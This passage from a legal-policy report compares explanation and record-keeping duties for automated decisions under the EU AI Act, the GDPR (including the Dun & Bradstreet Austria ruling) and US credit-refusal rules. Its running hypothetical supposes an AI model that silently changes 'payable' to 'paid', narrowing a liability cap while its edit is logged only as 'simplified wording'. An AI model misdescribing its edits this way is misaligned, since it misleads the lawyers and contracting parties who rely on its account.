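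A log of this kind makes a system's outputs visible and supports governance, but it does not contain the reasons for those outputs. A hiring system's log might show that the system received a CV at 09:14, scored it 41 out of 100 and moved it to the rejected pile. Even if every entry were accurate, the applicant would not know from the log whether the score reflected a missing qualification or a gap in employment.

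Logs can still help an investigator find a reason. If the log includes the CV and the exact version of the model, an engineer can run the model again without the employment gap and see whether the score rises. For most systems, Article 12 does not expressly require either item, so this test depends on what the provider chose to record. The Act deals with explanations in other articles. Article 13 covers information for deployers, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

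### The contract edit under each rule

None of these rules governs a private supply contract, but they can be applied to one as an exercise. In this example, the model changed "payable" to "paid", the lawyer accepted the edit, and the only reason given was "simplified wording".

| Rule | What someone would have to record | Who would supply it | Would "simplified wording" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
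| US electronic-records rule | The old word, the action, and the date and time | The software | The rule requires no reason |
| US laboratory-practice rule | The old word, the reason, the date and the person responsible | The lawyer | Probably, on its face |
| EU Annex 11 (2011) | The reason for the change, and who made it and when | The lawyer, with the software | Probably, on its face |
| Draft revised Annex 11 | The old and new words, the user, the time and the reason | The software and the lawyer, with an independent reviewer | Only if the reviewer accepts it |
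| Draft Annex 22 | In a critical use, the model could not make the edit. In other uses, a qualified person answers for the output | The lawyer | The draft asks for no reason for a single edit |
| Ramseyer rule | The whole definitions section, with "payable" struck out and "paid" in italics | The committee | The rule requires no reason |
| *Fox* and *Chenery* | An acknowledgement that the cap is changing, and the grounds for it at the time | The agency | No |
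| AI Act, Article 12 | Events during the system's use | The software | The article requires no reason |

"Simplified wording" would satisfy the laboratory-practice rule and the 2011 version of Annex 11 because they require a reason but set no standard for its quality. If the lawyer accepted the edit because "paid" was simpler, the entry would accurately record the lawyer's reason, but the model may have chosen the word for a different one.

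Under the draft revision of Annex 11, an independent reviewer would have to verify the reason for a change, but the draft does not expressly require them to trace what the change affects. The reviewer would approve this entry if they compared only the two words, because "paid" is shorter, but would send the edit back if they searched the contract for "Fees" and found clause 9.

*Fox* is the only standard here that would require disclosing the change to clause 9, because an agency must acknowledge a change in its position, and the position here is the size of the cap. An agency that called the edit a simplification would fail even if its drafter believed it. If the agency's lawyers later discovered that an insurer had wanted a lower cap, *Chenery* would prevent them from defending the edit on that ground, and the agency would have to decide the matter again. An acceptable entry might read: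 "Limits the supplier's liability in clause 9 to fees already received, which is less than before. The supplier's insurer will not cover more." The entry would have to be true, and the lawyer would have to write it before accepting the edit.

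## Naming the factors but not the how or why in US credit refusals

A US lender that refuses someone credit has to give reasons, and they must be the ones it acted on, much as *Chenery* requires of a federal agency. But the lender only has to name them. If it turned down an applicant partly because of how long she had lived at her address, it can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that counted against her.

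In 1976, Congress added the duty to give reasons for credit refusals to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the details in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal letter must either give the specific, principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score.

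### What the lender has to name

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, explains how much a reason must contain:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
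- The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

These rules require a faithful explanation even when a different one would be more plausible. An applicant might find "length of employment" easier to believe than "age of automobile", but if she lost points because of her car's age, the lender has to say so. This is process transparency in the sense of a reason for one result, but it covers only which inputs mattered, not what the lender's system did with them.

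The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, including one with a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. According to *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), most lenders keep to the listed reasons because proper use of the form counts as compliance. But if no listed reason is accurate, the lender must write in its own. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references". If it ticked "insufficient credit references", the applicant might collect references from finance companies, which this lender ignores.

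The reasons must also come from the stage or stages that led to the refusal. Some lenders score an application and then have a loan officer review it. If the applicant passed the scoring but the officer refused her, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed. If her score fell into a grey band and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review.

Many lenders also use a credit score from a credit bureau. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four. Those factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B.

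### What "length of residence" leaves out

The commentary says that a notice may give "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The shorter phrase omits the direction of the problem, which may seem harmless because most people would guess that the lender wanted a longer stay. They could be wrong. Selbst and Barocas cite a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980:

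| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 3 years 6 months to 7 years 5 months | Fewer than 39 |
| 7 years 6 months | 39 |

An applicant who had lived at her address for two years would score 27. She could reach 39 by staying another five and a half years, or by moving house. If she read "length of residence" and decided to stay, her score on this factor might not reach 39 until long after she needed the loan. The reason "too short a period of residence" would mislead her even more. An accurate explanation would need most of the table, and Selbst and Barocas point out that this much detail about every factor would probably overwhelm an applicant.

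The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 legislation seems to have expected more than the name of a factor. One of its examples of a useful reason was an applicant's "short residence in the area". Lenders are allowed to be that specific, and one of the CFPB's sample letters has an option stating that the applicant's employment "is not of sufficient length to qualify".

### Two approved ways to choose the reasons

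A traditional credit-scoring system gives points for each factor and adds them up. A low total may have several causes, so the lender needs a way to decide which ones were principal. The CFPB commentary describes two. Both subtract the applicant's points on each factor from an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls:

shortfall = average points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

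The difference is whose average the lender uses. It can take applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can take all applicants. Suppose a lender scores four factors and refuses someone with 50 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | **15** | 21 | 11 |
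| Age of car | 5 | 18 | **13** | 22 | **17** |
| Bank references | 20 | 24 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| Job tenure | 15 | 22 | 7 | 30 | **15** |
| Total | 50 | 89 | 39 | 99 | 49 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who barely passed produces "length of residence" and "age of automobile", while comparing her with all applicants produces "age of automobile" and "length of employment". Both methods are approved, and the application and scoring system are the same in each case. The lists differ because her largest shortfall is in length of residence when she is compared with people who barely passed, but in the age of her car when she is compared with the typical applicant.

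The disagreement depends partly on how many reasons the lender gives. If it gave three, both methods would select residence, car and job, but in a different order. The commentary doesn't specify how large a shortfall must be for a factor to count as principal, so a lender that stops at two can leave out a factor that another lender would have named. The lender also doesn't have to tell the applicant which average it used. She could get different letters from two lenders with identical scoring systems and conclude that they cared about different things.

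The applicant cannot learn from either list how to get the loan. With a pass mark of 85, for example, the lender would still refuse her even if she dealt with every reason in the letter. Raising her residence and car scores to the averages near the pass mark would add 28 points and bring her to 78. Raising her car and job scores to the averages for all applicants would add 32 and bring her to 82.

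A near miss creates the opposite problem. Taylor imagined a system with eight factors and an applicant who fell one point short. One more point on any factor would have changed the result, so each could be called the principal reason. Listing all eight would far exceed the four that the commentary considers helpful, but the choice of which four to list would be almost arbitrary. Selbst and Barocas think it would be more useful to tell the applicant that the lender added up points for eight factors and that she missed by one.

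Lenders may use other methods if the results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This could allow feature attributions such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. But the approved methods rely on each factor having its own points, and the commentary gives no test for similarity when a model combines hundreds of factors without scoring any of them separately.

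### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive ones

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people may have when they complain that they can't understand an automated decision. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them in practice. It is *nonintuitive* if people can see its rules but can't find a sensible explanation for why those rules would predict the outcome.

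A model can be nonintuitive without being inscrutable. A lender could print its whole scoring system on one page, with five points for an old car and 25 for a new one, and an applicant could check the arithmetic. She still might not understand why people with old cars would be worse at repaying loans, or know whether it was fair to count the car. Similarly, Selbst and Barocas mention a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer tended to stay longer in their jobs, but any explanation of this pattern is a guess.

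Inscrutable and nonintuitive models undermine refusal notices in different ways. If a model is inscrutable, the lender may not be able to tell which factors mattered most, so its notice may be wrong. Software can estimate each factor's importance by varying it while holding the others constant, but this works poorly when many factors each contribute a little, and those are the models for which lenders are most likely to want the software. If a model is only nonintuitive, the notice can be accurate and still leave the applicant with no way to judge the decision. The commentary's own example is "age of automobile," and the commentary requires only that the lender's stated reasons be accurate.

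Simplifying a model makes its rules easier to understand, but it does not explain why the rules are what they are. Most people fill that gap with intuition, which works well when a rule is obviously wrong. In one well-known case, a medical model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could see that this was backwards. The model had found this pattern because asthma patients reached hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Selbst and Barocas argue that if the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk instead, nobody would have known whether to trust it.

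They propose that developers document the choices behind a model, including what it predicts, which data it uses and which alternatives they rejected. US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk already recommends some documentation, mainly to show that a model works. For credit, the choice of what to predict may matter most. One lender's model might estimate the chance that an applicant will default, while another's estimates how much profit she will bring. Both lenders could refuse her and give "length of residence" as the reason. She would probably take this to mean she was a bad risk, but the second lender may have expected her to repay and refused her because she would not be profitable enough. Lenders do not have to disclose in the notice what their model predicts, because that is governance information and not a factor in the score.

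### The withdrawn circular and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify accurately why an applicant was refused. It concludes that the law does not let lenders use a model if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. It also warns that software used to explain a model's decisions afterwards only approximates the model. Lenders must therefore be able to check that these explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. However, the circular acknowledges in a note that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

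The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. On the same day it withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), which dealt with how lenders with AI or complex credit models use the sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents. According to NCLC (2025), the agency did not criticise any of them individually. The agency said that it now opposed guidance that added to the compliance burden, and that it was reducing its enforcement.

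The regulation and its official commentary are still in force, and they support the circular's main conclusion on their own. A lender that doesn't know which factors its model relied on cannot accurately describe them, and nothing in section 1002.9 exempts complex models. But the withdrawal removed the explicit warning about after-the-fact explanations. It probably also reduced the pressure on lenders to check those explanations, since an agency that is cutting back on enforcement is less likely to ask about them.

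The agency amended Regulation B twice in 2026 without changing the duty to give reasons. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, a rule issued on 22 April and effective 21 July dealt with disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises the rule but lists the notices in section 1002.9 among the parts of the regulation that the rule left unchanged.

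The other rule, issued on 1 May, covers the data lenders report on small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule eliminated data on the reasons for denial. Refused businesses can still get reasons from the lender, but the regulator will not receive them through this reporting system, which would have let it compare them across thousands of applications.

The April rule may still affect what an applicant can do with a notice. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race, more than others without sufficient business justification. Regulation B had recognised it as a form of discrimination since 1977. The amended version says that the Act does not provide for such claims, so anyone who brings one under the Act must persuade a court that the agency is wrong. The NCLC notes that mortgage applicants can still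 use the Fair Housing Act and that some state laws may help others. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside.

### Whether a short list is enough

The Senate committee hoped that notices would discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes and teach them how to improve their credit. A short list of factors serves some of these aims well. "No credit file" and "unable to verify income" need no further explanation, and an applicant can act on either. A lender with a points-based system can produce the list by subtraction, at almost no cost per letter. Standard labels make it easier to compare letters from different lenders, although the two approved methods make the comparison less reliable than it looks. The list also reveals little about the model, so the lender can keep its formula secret from competitors and from applicants who might game it.

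The duty may have done more by influencing lenders than through the letters. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that credit models mostly used factors with an obvious link to repayment, such as past payment history. They thought this was probably because lenders had to name their reasons. Many lenders also constrained their models so that an increase in a factor always moved the score in the same direction, which rules out anything like the residence scale that Taylor found. These choices may have made the models somewhat less accurate, because a more complex model can pick up patterns that a simple one misses.

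The list is much weaker as a basis for challenging a refusal, because so many of the obvious questions go unanswered:

| What the applicant might ask | Does Regulation B require an answer? |
|---|---|
| Which factors counted most against me? | Yes |
| What did the lender record for each factor? | No |
| Was my figure too high or too low? | No |
| How many points did I need, and how many did I get? | No |
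| Why does this factor predict repayment? | No |
| How did the lender treat other applicants? | No |

An applicant can dispute a fact if she suspects that the lender has it wrong. If she has lived at her address for nine years and the letter gives "length of residence" as a reason, she has good grounds to ask what the lender recorded. But she has almost no way to dispute the model. She can't argue that it gives residence too much weight, because she doesn't know the weight, and she can't show that it disadvantages a particular group, because she sees only her own result. Selbst and Barocas conclude that a notice provides no basis for a disparate-impact lawsuit. Notices also do little to constrain lenders that intend to discriminate. Such a lender can use a factor closely correlated with race, name it honestly and comply with the duty to give reasons, although the discrimination would still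 be illegal.

Lenders could easily close some of these gaps. They already have the figures they recorded and the points they awarded, so a notice could read "length of residence: 9 months recorded, 10 points out of 40". The applicant could then spot a wrong figure and see how many points she had lost on that factor. She would still not know why the lender counted length of residence or whether it should have.

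## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

A refused borrower in the United States can learn which factors counted against her but not how the lender used them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to more information than that when a decision about them is automated. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much more, until the EU's highest court answered much of the question in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second right to an explanation. As written, this right covers more decisions, but it probably has no practical effect yet.

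### What the GDPR says

The judgment in the phone case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), quotes the provisions that matter:

- Articles 13 and 14 require a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to give people certain information without waiting to be asked. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person, and Article 14 when they come from elsewhere.
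- Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and for much of the same information.
- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.
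- Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, says that people should also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers, along with their significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The word "explanation" appears only in the recital, which can help a court interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself.

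### The dispute over whether the right existed

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2017) argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs related to the prediction.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that Article 22 does not list explanation among its safeguards, although an earlier draft had included it in the binding text. They also argued that the information required by Article 13 can only describe the system in general, because a controller has to give it when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses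 the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. They concluded that people had only a right to be informed about how the system works. On this reading, a phone company that told applicants it scores them on age and address would never have to tell an applicant why her own score was low.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it and be enough for her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that a general description and a specific explanation are as separate as Wachter and colleagues had assumed. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows exactly how it works and what data it held about her can derive her own result. This works for a one-page scoring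 table but would not help anyone faced with a large neural network.

Edwards and Veale (2017) questioned whether the right was worth having. The subtitle of *Slave to the Algorithm?* calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for". Few people have the time or expertise to use an explanation, and unfairness to a group may not show in any one member's result. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which make organisations examine their systems before anyone complains. Most of these provisions are forms of process transparency in the governance sense.

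In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) thought the dispute had distracted from the rest of the regulation, which combines rights for individuals with continuing duties for companies. She still accepted that a right to an explanation existed and argued that its content depends on the rights it supports. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes her examples. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used.

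Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead because a model may give income half the weight overall even when one applicant's credit history decides her case.

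### When a score counts as a decision

People who wanted an explanation of a credit score faced another obstacle. The agency that calculated the score could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank that refused the loan could say that it didn't know how the score worked. In December 2023 the Court of Justice addressed this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Górski, the Court held that Article 22 covers the score itself if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 22 therefore applies to some decisions in which a person makes the final decision.

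In that case, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, had also proposed that the information cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. The Court did not have to settle that point until the phone case.

### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian woman, identified in the judgment as CK, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

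It had disclosed her score, which showed very good credit, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Neither disclosure explained the refusal, and the score contradicted it.

The remark about weighting would have been of little use even if it were true. Suppose a score is the average of four factors, each marked out of 100. Someone who gets 90 on every factor scores 90, and someone who gets 10 on every factor scores 10. The agency could truthfully tell both of them that it had weighted their data equally.

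In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law, either by withholding the information or by not properly explaining why it couldn't provide it. That ruling became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused. It said that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

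- the personal data used as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court worried that without a check like this, a controller could give false information, which would make the right useless. It referred many questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case.

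### What the Court required

The Court found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. It thereby rejected the narrow reading by Wachter and colleagues. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the information, since people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

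The Court also compared the regulation's language versions, which are equally authoritative. "Meaningful" becomes "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". Those two words became the core of the ruling, which requires the controller to explain, in a concise and easily understood form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result (paragraph 58).

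The word "actually" matters most for CK. In this report's terms, it requires a faithful explanation, because a plausible account of a procedure that the agency did not use would fail the test. The judgment then considers several kinds of disclosure:

| What the controller might disclose | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| A complex formula and nothing else | Not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible (paragraph 59) |
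| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, for the same reason (59) |
| Which personal data the system used | The explanation must make this clear, however complex the system is (61) |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A national court may find this sufficient for profiling like CK's (62) |
| The profile on which the phone company acted | She can ask for it under her general right of access (64) |
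| Why the score she received differed from the actual result | The agency must explain this (65) |

Under paragraph 59, more disclosure is not always better. A formula describes the computation completely and accurately, but most people could not work out from it why a company had refused them. The expert's list might still help a court or another expert, but the formula on it would not fulfil the agency's duty to CK.

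The statement approved in paragraph 62 is a counterfactual explanation, and it would give CK much more information than a US refusal notice must contain. Under the 1980 scoring table described earlier, an applicant lost points for a two-year stay at her address, and a US lender could give the reason as just "length of residence". Under the European ruling, a lender with the same table might write that she would have received the loan with either a much shorter or a much longer stay. She could then challenge a scale that scores both above hers.

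She would still not know why anyone thought a two-year stay made her a worse risk. It is unclear whether the lender would have to tell her. A counterfactual describes how the system behaves, while the word "principles" suggests the thinking behind it. Paragraph 62 says only that the national court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, so the court may also ask for more.

If the agency failed to give CK the profile it sent to the phone company, she can obtain it through her right of access. The agency must also explain why that profile contradicted the score it showed her. This rule is unusually practical because a person who holds two conflicting outputs needs no technical knowledge to see that something is missing.

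### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Under Austrian law, people generally could not access their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be balanced in each case. A controller that wants to protect a secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

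This partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. CK has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she may not be able to test what the agency tells her. But the authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. It could run her data through the formula to check whether the explanation is correct. The safeguard therefore depends on the authority's willingness and technical ability to check. CK's experience is not encouraging. She had asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling in her favour, and it accepted information that contradicted the refusal.

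### The AI Act's separate right

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act contained no right to an explanation. As AlgoSoc recounts, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce the number of bad decisions, and the right arrived later in the negotiations. It is now in Article 86, which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces in full. A person can use it if four conditions hold:

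- A deployer has made a decision about her.
- It made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 86 leaves out the systems in point 2 of the annex, which deals with critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
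- She considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

When Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies, the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority when both could apply.

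Article 86 of the AI Act mainly fills a gap in the GDPR's coverage of decisions that people make with a system's help. Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20. An applicant ranked 150th can probably rely on the GDPR, because the ranking alone ruled her out. An applicant ranked 12th, whom the recruiter rejected after reading her CV carefully, probably can't. Under Article 86 she could ask what part the ranking played and what the main reasons for the decision were. The article also covers decisions that use no personal data, which the GDPR does not.

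A deployer might tell her only that the system ranked her 12th and that the recruiter preferred candidates with a driving licence. That describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the system ranked her 12th. Article 86 does not expressly require the deployer to explain this.

AlgoSoc identifies another weakness, which is that the companies involved initially decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. A system in an Annex III area can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already finished. If the companies conclude that the system is not high-risk, an affected person has no right under Article 86.

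### Whether Article 86 applies yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, as the start date for the right to an explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force less than a week before that date. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules, including the logging duties. Those sections now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation did not change or postpone it. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not move.

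Formally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the original proposal, no AI system counts as high-risk until that section applies, even though Article 86 "may already apply". If so, the right to an explanation has no practical effect until then, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. A rejected applicant could argue that Annex III names the systems directly and that Article 86 requires nothing more, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk. It is safer to assume that the right takes practical effect in December 2027.

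Even then it may not cover older systems. Under another amended provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86. On that reading, a company could install hiring software in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe rejected applicants no explanation under the Act in 2030. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

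The Commission's reform package also proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written after the AI amendments took effect in late July 2026, reported that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation. The text that the Court interpreted in CK's case was therefore still in force.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
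| Which decisions? | Automated ones, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Must they involve personal data? | Yes | No |
| Who has to explain? | The controller, such as the credit agency | The deployer, such as the employer |
| What must they explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
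| Does it work yet? | Yes | Probably from December 2027 |

### How much Article 86 should require

BEUC wants the EU to interpret Article 86 broadly. It argues that the Court's method should apply to the article because it uses the word "meaningful", as the GDPR does. The content of the explanation should then depend on what the person is entitled to do with it. Under Article 85, people can complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the public body that enforces the AI Act. BEUC concludes that the explanation must tell them enough to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight.

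It also proposes that deployers give explanations without waiting for a request, and that a deployer that thinks it owes none be required to say why within a short, fixed time. A person who finds signs of a breach in the explanation could then take it to the authority.

BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, reads it much more broadly than its wording supports. The "main elements" of a decision to reject a job applicant would not normally include how the software company validated its model. That is governance information, and the right mainly concerns the reason for one result. But BEUC's argument from the article's purpose is respectable, because the Court used the same kind of argument about the GDPR. According to AlgoSoc, recital 171 of the AI Act also says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A court could accept that purpose without requiring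 every employer to send rejected applicants a validation report.

Górski makes a different objection, that explanations of how a model reached its output are the wrong thing to ask for. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, which is the case for accepting it. A judge has to justify a decision by setting out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but does not have to describe the brain activity that produced it. Górski wants a bank to justify refusing a borrower in the same way, whatever software it used.

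Part of the evidence comes from Górski's own earlier studies. In one, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had highlighted the fragments that mattered most to a model's classification. In another, tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the reasoning they worked with. If lawyers struggle with these explanations, a borrower who has been refused a loan is unlikely to understand them better.

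The distinction is useful because a faithful explanation may describe a bad reason. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had lived in a different postcode. This may be accurate, and would probably be enough to meet paragraph 62. But the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as Górski quotes it, requires lenders to assess people on relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, so the lender would also have to show that a postcode counts as such information. The European data protection guidelines similarly recommend telling people why the categories of data are considered pertinent.

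The danger is a justification that is sound but untrue. A bank could refuse an applicant because of her postcode, find afterwards that her expenses were high, and write a convincing letter citing them instead. In the United States, the *Chenery* rule would stop a federal agency from defending a decision that way, and the words "actually applied" should stop a European controller. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit false statements. Such rules could check that the letter is consistent with the law and the applicant's file, but establishing that its reason decided the case would also require evidence of what the scoring system did. An applicant needs both, because she can't judge whether a reason is good until she knows it is the real one.

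### Whether either right covers the contract edit

The customer whose liability cap fell when "payable" became "paid" could not use the GDPR right, because the edit is not a decision about a person. The customer is a company, the model did not evaluate anyone's personal data, and a lawyer reviewed the wording before both sides signed it. Article 86 would not help either, because Annex III does not list the editing of commercial contracts. To find out why the word changed, the customer has to ask the supplier during negotiations or seek the supplier's documents in a lawsuit. Its own lawyer may also owe it an explanation as part of their professional relationship.

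The answer could be different if the same edit appeared in a letter that decides something about a person. Suppose an official grants a tenant help with "rent payable from January to March", and a model, while tidying the letter, changes "rent payable" to "rent paid". Her rent is €700 a month, and she has paid for January but was waiting for the benefit to cover the rest. The edit reduces her benefit from €2,100 to €700.

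If nobody reads the letter before it goes out, she can argue that an automated process made the part of the decision that cost her €1,400. The letter concerns her personally and has legal effects, and under the *SCHUFA* ruling an automated step counts as a decision when it plays a determining role. The benefits office could reply that the official made the decision and the letter misreported it. National law would determine whether the letter or the official's file prevails, and if the file does, she needs a correction more than an explanation.

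| Situation | GDPR right? | Article 86, once it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contract between two companies | No | No |
| Benefits letter that a model edits and nobody reads | Arguably | Probably not, if the tool only tidies finished text |
| Benefits claim that a system assesses and an official approves | Yes, if the official draws strongly on the assessment | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
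| Dismissal notice that a model edits and a manager reads and signs | Probably not | Probably not |
| Dismissal based on a system's performance ratings | Yes, if the manager draws strongly on the ratings | Yes, if the system is high-risk |

In the fourth row, a manager who read and signed the notice has adopted its wording, and the employee's remedy would normally lie in employment law. The row may still seem harsh, because if the model changed "your position is redundant" to "your position is no longer suitable for you", it could affect the employee's claim to redundancy pay. AlgoSoc gives text processing as an example of a use that is unlikely to infringe anyone's rights, and a tool that polishes a manager's finished draft fits the exception for improving completed human work. Both classifications depend on the tool's purpose, not on the possible effect of changing a single word.

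Even where the GDPR right applies, the explanation might not reveal the edit. The benefits office could tell the tenant that she would have received €2,100 if she had paid all three months' rent. That counterfactual is accurate and may satisfy paragraph 62, but it presents the new wording as though it had always been the rule. To learn that the rule had changed, she would need the official's draft. Because the draft contains her personal data, her right of access lets her request at least the parts about her. She would then have two conflicting results, much as CK did, and could ask the office to explain the difference.

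## What professional users and supervisors must be able to check

Both European rights to an explanation, including Article 86 of the AI Act, belong to the affected person. A doctor, by contrast, has to judge a recommended treatment before anyone complains about it, and a bank examiner may never look at an individual loan. The rules for such professional users and supervisors mostly concern how well a system works and what its output means. Fewer rules cover the reason for a single result, and those rarely cover the computation that produced it.

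### Six types of explanation in the UK guidance

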